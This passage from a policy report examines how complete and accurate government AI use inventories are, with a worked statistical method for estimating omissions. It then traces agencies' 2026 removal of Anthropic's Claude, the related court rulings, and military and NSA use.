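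Only 15 of the 32 said they always or usually identified AI uses at an organizational level before deployment. The head offices of the other 17 could therefore have answered the survey without knowing about every AI system in use, so 74 is a minimum. The survey also excluded AI included by default in existing tools and staff members' own use of public chatbots.

Those exclusions would matter much more today. Gallagher (2026), in *AI only works well if the foundations are strong*, counts everyday software such as Copilot among the ways government now routinely uses AI. Compare the Cloud's *Every UK Government Department Now Uses AI* reports a newer survey in which all 30 departments used AI, up from 81% a year earlier. These figures aren't directly comparable with the 37%, because the survey that produced the 37% included many smaller bodies.

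The Netherlands Court of Audit (Algemene Rekenkamer) asked 70 government organizations to list the AI systems they were using or testing, or had tried in the previous five years, and all of them answered. They reported 433 systems, of which 120 were in use, 167 were experiments, 141 had ended and five had an unknown status. The police had the most in use, with 23.

Only 22 of the 433 AI systems (5%) were in the public algorithm register, according to Algemene Rekenkamer's *Focus op AI bij de rijksoverheid* (2024). Most of the 433 weren't running, but even if all 22 registered systems were, the register would have held only 18% of the systems in use. Registration wasn't compulsory at the time, so the omissions weren't violations.

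The auditors said they hadn't checked whether the lists were correct or complete. They also left out military and national security systems and officials' personal use of AI. None of the organizations reported using a system that the EU's AI Act would ban, but a few weren't sure, which suggests the lists had gaps.

The Netherlands Court of Audit also had doubts about the risk ratings. Its *AI deployed chiefly to increase efficiency of internal processes* (2024) warns that organizations have an incentive to rate a system as low risk to avoid stricter rules. US agencies have the same incentive when deciding whether a system is high-impact.

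Three weeks after the audit came out, the responsible minister answered a parliamentary committee's written questions about it (Tweede Kamer, *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden*, 2024). The committee could ask about specific findings, unlike the British members who asked how many tools were live. But in August 2025 the Dutch cabinet conceded that progress in registering AI systems was still insufficient, according to Privacy-Web's *Kamerbrief met kabinetsreactie op rapportage AI- en algoritmerisico’s Nederland* (2025).

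## Estimating how much an inventory misses

The Dutch auditors collected a list of systems reported by government organizations, which let them show that the public register held only 5% of those systems. Most people who review an inventory have no second list. They can check the entries for accuracy, but they have to estimate how many systems are missing.

### Checking the entries

GAO's December 2023 review is still the broadest official check of the inventories' accuracy. It covered 23 civilian agencies, 20 of which had reported a total of 1,241 current and planned AI use cases for fiscal 2022, with about 200 in use. GAO compared the inventories with the official instructions, ran electronic checks for obvious errors and questioned officials. Five agencies, including the Justice Department, had given complete information for every entry, while the other 15 had gaps or errors in their inventories.

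| Problem | Entries | Share of the 1,241 |
|---|---:|---:|
| No life cycle stage | 346 | 28% |
| A stage that was not among the permitted answers | 151 | 12% |
| Research that the rules excluded | 277 | 22% |

In total, 497 entries (40%) had either no stage or an invalid one, so the figure of about 200 in use is a minimum. Veterans Affairs, for example, had entered "FDA approved" as a stage, which could easily describe a tool that doctors were using. If all 497 had been running, the number in use would have been close to 700.

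GAO also found that the State Department had removed 15 entries after deciding they weren't AI. Some agencies blamed staff mistakes or a different reading of the instructions. State said it had listed research projects because it expected them to go into use later.

GAO's review tested whether agencies had filled in the form correctly, and the Justice Department had done so for all four of its entries. Its 2024 list had 240 entries. New tools and new rules explain some of that sixtyfold rise, but probably not all of it. The Small Business Administration, which had overlooked its loan-screening tool, had no entries for GAO to check.

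A second GAO report, in February 2024, examined the two cybersecurity entries in DHS's AI inventory. Officials told GAO that one of them, a tool for modeling cybersecurity threats called Automated Scoring and Feedback, wasn't AI. DHS reviewed entries before adding them but acknowledged that it didn't confirm whether they were AI. GAO wrote that the mistake "raises questions about the overall reliability" of the inventory, according to Nextgov's *DHS inventory of AI systems for cybersecurity is ‘not accurate’* (2024).

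A sample of two is too small to estimate the error rate with useful precision. Even if GAO had picked the two entries at random, finding one error would be compatible with a rate anywhere from about 1% to 99%.

DHS responded in October 2024 with guidance that makes an inventory manager in each component responsible for accuracy and requires the manager to consult people who know a tool before adding it. GAO then closed its recommendation, citing the new procedure but not mentioning any rechecking of entries. Three months later the DHS inspector general reported that the department had no formal process for validating this data, though that audit may have covered the period before the guidance.

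### Missing safeguards and conflicting labels

The most useful accuracy check on the 2025 inventories comes from Brookings, which found in April 2026 that more than 85% of deployed high-impact entries lacked some required information about safeguards.

The 85% figure may overstate how many of these systems ran without safeguards. Brookings counted a field as missing if the agency had written "in process" for a tool that was already deployed. A blank field could mean that nobody tested the tool, or that nobody updated the form after testing it. Agencies also compiled most of these lists before the safeguards were due on April 3, 2026. DHS filled in most of its fields in its July revision, so the share has probably fallen since.

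Anyone who repeats the count should keep blank fields, "in progress" and real answers in separate columns. If a deployed tool is still marked "in progress" after April 3, they should ask the agency about it, because the agency should have stopped using the tool by then unless it had a waiver.

The high-impact labels are harder to check. The 32 downgrades that Brookings counted aren't necessarily errors, because OMB had narrowed the test between the two years. Conflicting entries are stronger evidence of mistakes. Two offices in the Justice Department listed what appears to be the same use of PATTERN, a tool that predicts whether prisoners will reoffend, but only one called it high-impact. If the use is the same, at least one label is wrong.

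Brookings found a similar split inside DHS. When an AI tool's output was not the principal basis for a decision, ICE reported that the tool had been presumed high-impact but was determined not to be. CBP labeled tools high-impact while noting that their output was not the sole basis for action. Froude (2026), in *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance*, argues that DHS uses human review to avoid the high-impact label and that this defense rests on a fallacy. CBP's entries show that an agency can cite human review and still accept the label.

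Agencies also disagree about what to include in their inventories. According to Brookings, some listed statistical programming languages such as R and Stata as use cases, occasionally more than once, while others left them out. An outsider can easily find such cases by sorting the government-wide file by product name, though inconsistent spelling slows the search.

### How GAO and its critics can both be right about DHS

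In February 2026, GAO found that the inventory DHS had published the month before contained the required information (EconoTimes, *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain*, 2026). This was an improvement on the department's 2023 inventory, in which GAO had found gaps. But in October, Levinson-Waldman and Stafford concluded that DHS and ICE had failed to meet even the Trump administration's minimal AI transparency standards (*DHS's AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law*, Just Security, 2026).

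The entry for Mobile Fortify, ICE's face recognition app, helps explain the difference. In an update dated June 12, 2026, DHS described the app as deployed and high-impact. It said ICE does not own, train, test or evaluate the matching models, which CBP runs. DHS answered "Yes, sufficient monitoring protocols have been established" on monitoring for harm to privacy and civil rights.

An auditor checking for required information could accept that answer because it fills the field. But DHS gave no monitoring results or performance rate, so the public still couldn't tell how often the app identifies the wrong person. EconoTimes reports that Levinson-Waldman and Stafford objected to this lack of detail, which is a different question from the one GAO answered.

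The rules allow much of this vagueness. OMB's 2024 memo explicitly required agencies to assess whether a system performed worse for some demographic groups. The 2025 memo doesn't repeat that requirement, though it still requires impact assessments that cover data on protected groups. An agency can therefore complete the form without publishing how performance differs between groups, the figure that critics of face recognition most want.

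The reviewers also seem to treat unfinished work differently, so the same entry can pass one review and fail another. In January DHS had marked several of Mobile Fortify's safeguards as still in progress. Brookings would count those safeguards as missing, while GAO seems to have accepted such answers as providing the required information.

The charge that DHS broke the administration's own standards is more serious than a complaint about thin descriptions, but it can be consistent with GAO's finding. The standards go beyond the January form. They include the April deadline, which DHS missed, and a requirement to give written reasons for overturning a high-impact presumption. GAO's finding also covered only what DHS had filed, so a system DHS left out could not have affected it.

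### Estimating the total from two lists

A confirmed omission, such as Mobile Fortify's absence in July 2025 or the Treasury Department's unlisted use of Claude, proves that an inventory is incomplete, but estimating how much it misses requires a second list.

Auditors can sometimes compare an agency's public inventory with its internal one. The DHS inspector general found 66 use cases on the department's internal inventory that were missing from public reporting, and DHS had given no formal justification for leaving them out, according to EconoTimes. The news coverage doesn't specify which year's public list the auditors used. If they used the 2023 list, which had 67 use cases according to Just Security's *A Start for AI Transparency at DHS with Room to Grow*, the public list covered about half of the use cases the department knew about (67 of 133). GAO counted only 41 DHS use cases for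 2023, which would lower the share to 38% (41 of 107). Both shares are upper limits on coverage, because the internal list may have had gaps too.

Outsiders can't see agencies' internal lists, but they can build their own from contracts, privacy assessments, records requests and leaks. Although neither list will be complete, the overlap between them gives an estimate of how many systems exist. Biologists use the same reasoning to count fish in a lake. They catch some fish, mark them and put them back. If 60% of a second catch are marked, the first catch probably contained about 60% of the fish in the lake.

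For an AI inventory, the method has five steps:

1. Fix the date, the scope and the unit. An example would be AI use cases deployed in one bureau on December 31, 2025, excluding national security systems.
2. Clean the inventory by removing entries that are planned, retired or not AI. Call the number left n1.
3. Build the second list without consulting the inventory, and keep only systems with evidence that they are AI and deployed. Call this number n2.
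4. Match the lists and count the systems on both. Call this number m.
5. Estimate the total as (n1 + 1)(n2 + 1)/(m + 1) − 1.

The simpler formula n1 × n2/m follows directly from the fish reasoning, but it tends to come out too high when the numbers are small. The version in step 5, called the Chapman estimator, corrects for this. It also gives an answer when the lists have no systems in common, although that answer is not very reliable.

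Suppose a bureau's inventory has 40 deployed AI use cases. A searcher independently finds 25, of which 15 are also on the inventory. The estimated total is 41 × 26/16 − 1, or about 66. The inventory therefore covers about 61% of the estimated total (40/66).

| | Found by the searcher | Not found by the searcher | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| On the inventory | 15 | 25 | 40 |
| Not on the inventory | 10 | about 16 (estimated) | about 26 |
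| Total | 25 | about 41 | about 66 |

The two lists together name 50 systems, and the method estimates that about 16 more are missing from both. It does not identify those systems or the offices that run them.

The estimate is also imprecise. Its variance is approximately (n1 + 1)(n2 + 1)(n1 − m)(n2 − m)/[(m + 1)²(m + 2)], which here is about 61, so the standard error (its square root) is 7.8. The rough 95% range is therefore 50 to 81 systems, which puts coverage between 49% and 80%. Reporting "61%" without that range overstates the precision of the estimate.

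The estimate is more reliable when the two sources overlap more. In the earlier example, an auditor's staff survey found 18 tools and the logs showed 15, with 12 in both. The same formula gives a total of about 22 tools, and the auditor already knew of 21.

#### Errors that distort the overlap

Matching mistakes can distort the estimate more than the choice of formula. If two of the searcher's 10 unlisted systems are in the inventory under other names, the overlap rises from 15 to 17, the estimate falls to 58 and coverage rises to 69%. If two of the 15 matches are false, the estimate rises to 75 and coverage falls to 53%. The list of matches is worth publishing so that others can check it.

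The unit of counting can cause similar trouble. One contract may support five use cases, and if the second list counts it as one system while the inventory has five entries, the overlap is meaningless. A system on the second list that the agency bought but never deployed also makes coverage look worse than it is, because it can't match anything on a correct inventory.

The scope of the second list also affects whether the estimate is fair to the agency. The Justice Department acknowledged that its 2025 inventory was incomplete because laws and policies restrict what it can share, according to FEDagent's *DOJ Expands AI Use for Law Enforcement*. If the second list includes systems that the department may lawfully withhold, the result measures how much the public can't see rather than how much the department failed to report.

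### Why the estimate is usually too low

The formula works only if being on one list doesn't make a system more or less likely to be on the other, which is rarely true for AI inventories. A large purchased system with a contract, a privacy assessment and a well-known vendor is easy for the agency to list and for a searcher to find, while a script that one analyst wrote is hard for both.

Suppose an agency really has 100 deployed systems, half of them well documented and half obscure.

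| | Systems | On the inventory | Found by the searcher | On both lists |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Well documented | 50 | 40 | 30 | 24 |
| Obscure | 50 | 10 | 5 | 1 |
| All | 100 | 50 | 35 | 25 |

The formula gives 51 × 36/26 − 1, or about 70 systems, which implies 72% coverage, but true coverage is 50%. The overlap was misleadingly large because the searcher mostly found well-documented systems, most of which the agency had already listed.

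Estimating the two groups separately and adding the results gives about 82 systems. This is a better estimate, but the figure for the obscure group depends on a single match. A searcher could split a real list by bureau, or into bought and in-house tools, if each group has enough matches.

Searchers create some of this dependence themselves. Someone who takes vendor names from the inventory and looks up their contracts will mostly find systems that the inventory already lists. This search can help them learn about known systems, but it can't be used to estimate how many the inventory misses. News reports can also create dependence by prompting an agency to list a system. Comparing the reports with a copy of the inventory saved before they were published avoids this problem.

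ICE's leaked staff guide from May 2024 would be a promising second list to compare with the inventory, once the searcher had picked out the systems that used AI. The comparison should include only the department's inventory entries for the investigative branch that wrote the guide. If ICE had compiled both lists from the same catalog of approved software, they would have the same gaps.

Dependence can also push the estimate too high. If reporters look specifically for unlisted systems, a list built from their stories will overlap very little with the inventory. Such a list is good evidence that the inventory omits those systems, but it is a very poor sample for estimating coverage.

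With a third list, analysts can count the known systems in each of the seven possible combinations of lists and test whether two of the lists overlap more than chance would suggest. Statistical models can then adjust for the extra overlap, but they still need an assumption about the systems on none of the lists, and nobody can check that assumption against the data.

Adding more lists doesn't help with systems that every method misses. If the bureau with 40 inventory entries, 25 independent finds and 15 matches also had 34 tools that no search could reach, perhaps staff members' personal chatbot accounts or models inside products that nobody recognizes as AI, it would have about 100 systems, and its inventory would cover 40% of them. The estimate would still be 66, because the three numbers in the formula would not change.

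If the matching is sound, "at least about 66 systems of the kinds that these two sources can detect" is more accurate than "66 systems". The number should come with a list of the kinds of system that each source can't detect. For frontier models the list will be long, since embedded models and free accounts are among the most likely omissions.

### Whether more entries mean better coverage

Federal agencies listed 710 AI use cases in their inventories in 2023 and 3,611 in 2025. Agencies may now be catching much of what they used to miss, and there is some evidence for this. The number of agencies with entries grew from 21 to 41 over the same period, and Brookings thinks clearer guidance probably caused part of the growth. The Federation of American Scientists, a science policy nonprofit, notes that OMB widened the inventory's scope and standardized the definitions of AI before the 2024 round.

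But Brookings also thinks that agencies are using more AI, and coverage can fall as use grows. If every entry is correct, the number of entries marked as deployed equals the number of deployed systems times coverage. Suppose the bureau that listed 40 of its 66 systems lists 60 of 120 a year later. Its inventory is 50% longer, but its coverage has fallen from 61% to 50%.

The kind of AI that agencies added is a rough way to tell the two causes apart. GAO, which counted generative AI separately, found that use cases across 11 agencies rose from 571 in 2023 to 1,110 in 2024.

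| Agency | 2023 | 2024 | Share of the increase that was generative AI |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Health and Human Services | 157 | 271 | 96% |
| Homeland Security | 41 | 183 | 22% |
| Interior | 38 | 180 | 18% |
| Veterans Affairs | 40 | 229 | 14% |
| All 11 agencies | 571 | 1,110 | 46% |

Generative AI tools were new to most offices in 2023, so nearly all the growth at Health and Human Services looks like real adoption. At Veterans Affairs, however, non-generative AI use cases rose from 39 to 201 in a year, and the department seems unlikely to have adopted that many conventional models so quickly. Many were probably older tools that it had not listed before or that the new rules had brought into scope. The same is probably true of the Interior Department, whose jump from 38 entries to 180 also appears in *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Development* (2025), a short oversight report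 on the department.

This evidence is only suggestive, because agencies also adopted conventional models during that year. The baselines are also unreliable. DHS's growth from 2023 to 2024 was 346% by GAO's counts, but 136% if one compares the 67 use cases Just Security found in the older inventory with the 158 active ones in the newer. The Federation of American Scientists described the government-wide total of more than 1,700 as a 200% increase, but 1,757 is only 147% above the baseline of 710. The later total of 2,133 is 200% above 710.

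A shorter inventory can be more accurate. GAO found that nine agencies, including NASA, had listed research projects that the rules excluded. NASA reported 390 use cases for fiscal 2022 and 33 for 2023. If most of the dropped entries were research, the list became more accurate, and most of the drop does not reflect tools that NASA should have reported.

#### Using start dates to find past omissions

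The start dates of new entries are better evidence of how much an inventory misses than the totals are. If a deployed tool is new to this year's list but the agency started using it before last year's list, last year's list omitted it. A tool with a later start date reflects real growth.

The January 2026 DHS inventory had nearly 37% more entries than the July 2025 version, according to FedScoop. Mobile Fortify and ELITE, the Palantir address tool, were both new to the inventory, although ICE had started using them in May and June 2025. At least part of the increase therefore came from late reporting.

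The same check gives an upper limit on past coverage. Suppose the bureau with 40 deployed entries adds 30 in the next year, and 12 of them have start dates from before the first list. At least 52 systems were then running at the time of the first list, so it covered at most 40 of 52, or 77%. True coverage was probably lower, because some systems would still be missing from the second list. The two-list estimate of 61% is consistent with this limit.

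The main weakness is the date field, which agencies fill in inconsistently. The searcher also has to start by matching tools that were renamed between the two lists. If a reporting rule changed between the lists, the entries added because of that change are best excluded, since the agency had no duty to report them earlier.

The ceiling for a given year can only stay the same or fall as later inventories reveal more old tools. A searcher who has saved each version can recalculate it every January, and the ceiling for 2025 may still be falling in 2028.

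## The 2026 order to remove Claude as a test of what agencies knew

On February 27, 2026, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using products from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. To comply, each agency had to find Anthropic's models in its systems, whatever product name they ran under. The order also gave reporters a chance to compare what agencies removed with what they had listed in their inventories a month earlier.

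The order followed a contract dispute. Anthropic barred its customers from using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" terms into its AI contracts. On February 24 he gave Anthropic three days to accept them, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), and Anthropic refused. Trump then ordered agencies to "IMMEDIATELY CEASE" using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Defense Department and similar users six months to phase it out. The same day, Hegseth announced that he was having Anthropic designated a supply chain risk, which lets the department exclude a supplier from its systems on security grounds. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic* (2026) gives the full sequence of events.

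### Which inventories named Claude

In the first days after the order, FedScoop's *NASA chatbots, Treasury coding, OPM drafting* reviewed the 2025 inventories of 20 agencies. Roughly half mentioned Claude or Anthropic, which FedScoop judged almost certainly an undercount. The clearest gap was at the Treasury Department. Its inventory doesn't mention Claude, but a spokesman said that "roughly 100 Treasury engineers" had been using Anthropic's products to write code.

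Treasury may not have broken any rule. Writing code is one of the 20 common uses that agencies can report collectively, without naming the product. If Treasury reported its use of Claude that way, the inventory worked as OMB designed it but didn't show that Treasury's engineers depended on Claude.

OMB's government-wide file mentions Claude 25 times, or in about 0.7% of its entries if each mention is a separate entry. Most of the mentions came from the State Department and HHS, according to Government Executive. Microsoft's Copilot had about four times as many. An order to remove another company's models could have been much harder to carry out from the inventory, because "Copilot" names a family of products and doesn't identify the underlying model.

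Agencies would have had far less to remove in 2023. GAO's *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025) counted 32 generative AI use cases at 11 agencies in 2023 and 282 in 2024. Generative AI's share of these agencies' listed use cases rose from about 6% to 25%.

GAO had to confirm with the agencies which of their entries used generative AI. Of the 282 that did, agencies had only just initiated 84 and were still buying or developing another 75. They were testing, operating or retiring the other 123 (44%). About 61% of the 282 were for internal support work, such as improving written communications and summarizing reports.

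GAO's figures can't be used to count frontier models, since some generative tools run on much smaller models. They also exclude the Defense Department and depend on how agencies define research. NASA had generative AI entries in 2023 but none in 2024, and its officials attributed the fall in its total to a clarified definition of research. The 2025 inventory included two NASA chatbots that ran on Claude.

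#### Did the agencies that used Claude list it?

Officials at seven civilian agencies acknowledged using Claude, either publicly or in internal messages that reporters obtained. The table compares these acknowledgments with the 2025 inventories.

| Agency | What officials acknowledged | Claude in the 2025 inventory? |
|---|---|---|
| Treasury | Roughly 100 engineers coded with Anthropic's products | No |
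| State | Its internal chatbot, StateChat, offered Claude | Yes |
| HHS | Staff had enterprise access | Yes |
| Office of Personnel Management (OPM) | It was in the first steps of adopting Claude | Yes, until March |
| NASA | It would meet the six-month deadline | Yes |
| International Trade Administration | It "no longer uses Claude" | Yes |
| Energy | It first bought Claude in 2024 | Yes |

Six of the seven (86%) had named Claude, which is better than the inventories' reputation would suggest. But seven agencies are too few for a firm conclusion. Even if they were a random sample, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 42% to nearly 100%.

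They were not a random sample either. Reporters probably contacted NASA, OPM and the International Trade Administration because Claude was in their inventories, and an agency chosen that way automatically counts as a success. Without those three, the score is three out of four. An agency that used Claude, left it off its inventory and never spoke to a reporter can't appear in the table, so 86% is probably too high. This selection problem also means these acknowledgments can't serve as the second list in a two-list estimate.

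The table omits the Secret Service, which also stopped using Claude. Its parent department, DHS, mentioned Anthropic's tools in its inventory, but that entry may describe another component's use.

An agency that named Claude once may also have left out other uses of it. Thousands of HHS employees used Anthropic's products, and a handful of inventory entries can't show everything they did with them.

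### How Claude got into agencies' systems

The simplest route was a direct license. HHS had one for its staff and was among the agencies that accepted GSA's offer of Claude at a nominal price. An agency should be able to find such a license easily, because it pays the bill and manages the accounts.

Other agencies got Claude through Palantir. StateChat, which thousands of State Department staff use to summarize, draft and translate, is built with Palantir's software. Anthropic also relied on Palantir's security approval for sensitive government work, so searching approved products for "Anthropic" could have missed Claude even where agencies used it lawfully.

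Cloud companies also sell access to Claude. Amazon offers it through Bedrock, a service that gives customers models from several developers, and Anthropic has a similar partnership with Google Cloud. An agency may need only its existing cloud account to use Claude.

The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) had the longest chain. Its cybersecurity center reviewed potential incidents with a product from the security company Andesite AI, which the VA's inventory entry says uses "AWS Bedrock (via Claude Sonnet)". Outsiders know that the product relied on Claude only because someone at the VA wrote all three names in a free-text field, and the form did not require more than Andesite's name.

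Contractors can use Claude to make products that don't contain it. In Washington Technology's *Vendors struggle to navigate the Anthropic ban's fallout*, a technology industry source said contractors might use Claude to test a product's security or review its code. The head of AI at Labrynth, which makes software for permits and compliance, said the company had moved its customer-facing products to Google's Gemini but still used Claude internally to write code. Contractors found no official guidance on whether the order covered such work. Agencies would have struggled to answer contractors' questions, since the purchasing rules don't require agencies to ask which AI a contractor chooses to use.

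Spending records show very little of this. The Congressional Research Service found just one contract with Anthropic itself on USAspending, a 2026 State Department award worth $18,960. The Defense Department agreement, with a ceiling of $200 million, wasn't there. Licenses that agencies bought from other sellers weren't listed under Anthropic's name either.

Orders through resellers are easier to find by searching for the product. The Federal Communications Commission ordered Claude from the reseller Carahsoft in May and July 2026 (orders 273FCC26F0051 and 273FCC26F0081). FedScoop found the orders on SAM.gov.

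### How fast civilian agencies switched it off

The speed of the removal can be read as evidence that agencies had some idea where they were using Claude. HHS and GSA removed it within hours of Trump's post, and OPM stopped using it shortly afterwards. The International Trade Administration stopped within days. Treasury moved its engineers to OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini and said that the change had "proceeded easily". State told staff who had built their own assistants on Claude to switch by March 6, a week after the order.

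This is strong evidence about tools that an agency licenses centrally. A department that buys accounts for its staff can turn them all off from one place, as HHS did, without an inventory. The evidence is much weaker for models inside other products, where someone has to find the dependency before removing it.

HHS's messages suggest that this discovery had barely begun. Its AI office first told staff that it was "disabling enterprise Claude". The following Monday, three days after cutting off staff, it told the technology chiefs of HHS's divisions to plan for the possible loss of other systems that relied on Anthropic. It wanted them to concentrate on "understanding dependencies and identifying potential alternatives", according to FedScoop.

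The speed also caused problems. The Hill's *'Nobody really knows:' Pentagon clash with Anthropic throws agencies into limbo* (2026) reported that HHS employees had only a few hours to save their work, and some lost chats and code. An HHS leader expected much more trouble for "agencies who built programmatic systems on it".

Many agencies didn't move quickly, or didn't say whether they had. NASA chose to use the six-month phase-out. An Energy Department spokesperson said on March 17 that the department was still reviewing its contracts and uses of Anthropic's technology. Veterans Affairs, Energy, DHS, Labor and Interior did not answer FedScoop's questions in early March about their plans, although their inventories suggested they used Anthropic's tools. The claim that most civilian agencies removed Claude within days therefore fits the agencies that explained what they did, but it may not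 be true of all the agencies that had it.

The agencies with the harder searches also never had to finish them. On March 26, a federal judge blocked the order, 27 days after Trump issued it and five months before the phase-out was due to end. Nobody knows how many embedded copies of Claude the civilian agencies would have found if they had kept looking.

#### A new model under the same name

An inventory entry may reveal little about a change of model, as StateChat shows. Defense One's *StateChat users move to older AI model as State dumps Anthropic* (2026) reported that the State Department replaced the chatbot's Claude Sonnet 4.5 with OpenAI's GPT-4.1, whose training data ended in May 2024, 13 months earlier than Claude's. StateChat kept its name, users and purpose, so it was still the same use case in inventory terms, and a reader who checks the list once a year could easily miss the switch.

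The source who told FedScoop about the removal said the order had vindicated the department's decision to build StateChat on several models. That design makes a model easy to replace. It also means that the models State uses can change from one week to the next, so any statement about which ones it uses needs a date.

### OPM edits its inventory

OPM's public inventory listed Claude as a tool "used across OPM for summarization, drafting, and decision support" in a sandbox (a controlled test environment). An update dated March 4, five days after the order, omitted the entry. FedScoop's *OPM drops Claude, adds Grok and Codex to AI use disclosure* compared the two versions.

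Removing a tool from the inventory after an agency stops using it isn't improper in itself, but the next yearly inventory should list it as retired. If OPM's 2026 inventory doesn't list Claude as retired, only saved copies of the earlier inventory and press reports will show that OPM tried it.

The same update added xAI's chatbot Grok as a tool in production and Codex as a tool in testing. OPM said that work on both had begun before the order and that neither was a replacement for Claude. It also added the security tool Wiz, the customer service software Zendesk, Waze, Google Maps and the iPhone. OPM listed start dates before 2026 for all five, which means its January list had missed at least five tools already in use, though it is debatable whether an iPhone is an AI use case.

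OPM labeled Grok and Codex "Low-impact" and some other tools "Medium-impact". OMB's memo defines neither term, and OPM said it planned to change its format and labels. Anyone who filters the inventories for high-impact uses should therefore read OPM's list by hand.

### The court rulings

Anthropic filed two lawsuits on March 9 because the Defense Department had designated it a supply chain risk under two different laws. The lawsuits had opposite outcomes.

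In California, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked Trump's order and one of the designations on March 26. GSA then put Anthropic back in its catalog and on its USAi platform. On August 27 Lin ruled that the government had retaliated illegally against the company and denied it due process. She struck down that designation and Hegseth's ban on business between military contractors and Anthropic, according to FedScoop's *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules* (2026).

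Lin ruled for the government on some claims against agencies that had taken no action on the ban or had acted only temporarily. The case file therefore covers what individual agencies did, and a searcher can use it to check an agency that never spoke to reporters.

On September 25, a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other designation, which rests on a 2018 law about security in government purchasing. The majority noted that restrictions Anthropic builds into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked (Deutscher, 2026, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon's Claude ban*). Anthropic said it was considering further review.

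As of mid-October, when the Congressional Research Service last updated its summary, the Defense Department could keep Claude out of its systems, while civilian agencies could use it. The Energy Department's top IT official said that "everybody wants" Claude, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic faces different government responses as Pentagon battle continues* (2026). Anthropic extended GSA's discounted offer of Claude from the end of September to October 31 (Will, 2026, *Anthropic extends its GSA OneGov deal for Claude by one month*). GSA's website should show whether a new offer has replaced it.

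The 2026 inventories, probably due in late January 2027, will be hard to interpret on this point. An agency that had Claude in February, dropped it in March and brought it back in the summer can correctly list it as deployed, and the form does not require it to mention the gap.

### The Defense Department's removal

The Defense Department had more to remove and took much longer. Trump's phase-out period ended in late August. The department's own order, dated March 6, told staff to remove Anthropic's products as soon as practical and within 180 days, by September 2.

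The department missed both dates. On September 10 Emil Michael, its head of research and engineering, told reporters that "about 90%" of the classified work had moved to other models and that the rest would follow by the end of the month (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). In mid-October Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, told CBS that the Pentagon no longer used Anthropic's models and that the change hadn't disrupted operations (Belfiore, 2026, *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic*).

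If both men were right, the removal took more than six months. Both claims are hard to check. Michael didn't say whether the 90% referred to systems, users or the volume of work, though the figure implies that someone in the department has a list of where Claude was running, or believes they do. Sankar works for a contractor that had built Claude into its own product, so he has a commercial reason to say replacing it went smoothly.

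#### Claude inside Maven

That product is the Maven Smart System, which the military uses to analyze intelligence and select targets. Palantir integrated Claude into it in 2024. After Trump's order, American forces were still using Maven extensively in their offensive against Iran, according to a Washington Post report cited in Futurism's *Killer Claude*. The Wall Street Journal reported that the Pentagon had used Claude to select targets there.

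The public evidence doesn't give a clear date for Claude's removal from Maven. A Marine Corps colonel told Janes on March 20 that the Marines would not use Claude in Maven (*US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs*). In September Michael said all the Maven work had moved "months ago". Both statements could be true if the services switched at different times. A user of Maven might not have known which model was answering, and no public document records the change.

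Michael also said that the Pentagon had been "solely reliant on one model" and called this a mistake. No public inventory covers these systems. Someone reading the Defense Department's public documents would have seen the July 2025 agreements with four AI companies and might reasonably have concluded that the department was using all four about equally.

The ban also can't stop staff from paying for Claude themselves. A US official with access to GenAI.mil, the department's chatbot platform, told Vincent that they pay for Claude at home and can do in 20 minutes what would take four hours on government systems. The official didn't say what kind of work this was. If any of it was official business, Michael's 90% probably didn't include it.

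### How the public learned about classified use

Because no inventory covers classified networks, everything that outsiders know about Claude on them came from somewhere else.

The earliest source was Anthropic itself, which stated in June 2024 that it was the first AI company to deploy frontier models on classified government networks. Companies like to announce such firsts, so their statements are good evidence that a model is available but poor evidence of how anyone uses it. In 2026, within hours of Anthropic's blacklisting, OpenAI announced a deal to put its models on classified networks, according to Scientific American.

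By May 1, 2026, the Pentagon had agreed to use models and services from xAI, Google and six other companies in classified systems. A searcher can learn from these agreements which vendors to ask about, but not which model does which job.

The lawsuits revealed details that neither companies nor contracts had provided. The appeals court's opinion describes Claude as integrated into the Defense Department's information systems and records that the model had refused some government users' requests. To defend its ban, the department had to explain how much it depended on the product. Lawsuits between an agency and its supplier are rare, but their files are useful because both sides know which systems are involved and have reason to describe them.

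Leaks supplied most of the rest, and they are the main reason anyone knows about the National Security Agency (NSA).

#### The NSA and Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic gave a limited number of organizations access to Mythos Preview, a model that is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. On April 19 Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported, citing two sources, that the NSA, which is part of the Defense Department, was using it. One of the sources said that use was spreading within the department. At the time, government lawyers were arguing in court that Anthropic's tools endangered national security.

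Axios's report relied on two anonymous sources, which is fairly thin evidence for a claim about a secret agency. The NSA didn't respond to Axios, and both Anthropic and the Pentagon declined to comment. Reuters could not immediately verify the report (*National Security Agency is using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist, Axios reports*, 2026).

Later reports made it much more credible. The Next Web's *The US blacklisted Anthropic as a security threat* relayed a New York Times report that Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, had authorized the NSA to keep using an advanced Anthropic model because the agency lacked the chips to run alternatives on its classified networks. On June 23, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that parts of the agency had lost access to Mythos 5, the model's successor, so they must have had it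 before. Anthropic had also disabled Mythos 5 for all its customers for a time that month because of export controls, so the supply chain dispute may not have been the only cause of the NSA's loss of access.

Judge Lin cited the government's dealings with Anthropic over Mythos as a reason to doubt that officials really feared the company. By then, a leak about one agency's software had become part of the argument in federal court.

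Axios couldn't determine how the NSA was using Mythos. Other organizations mostly used it to search their own systems for weaknesses, but an intelligence agency could also use such a model to search other people's systems.

Anthropic's own list of users was also incomplete. Axios reported that the company had given around 40 organizations access to the model but publicly named only 12. One source said the NSA was among the unnamed ones. The NSA's British counterparts, by contrast, had already said they had access through the UK's AI Security Institute.

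## What a register of frontier model deployments would need

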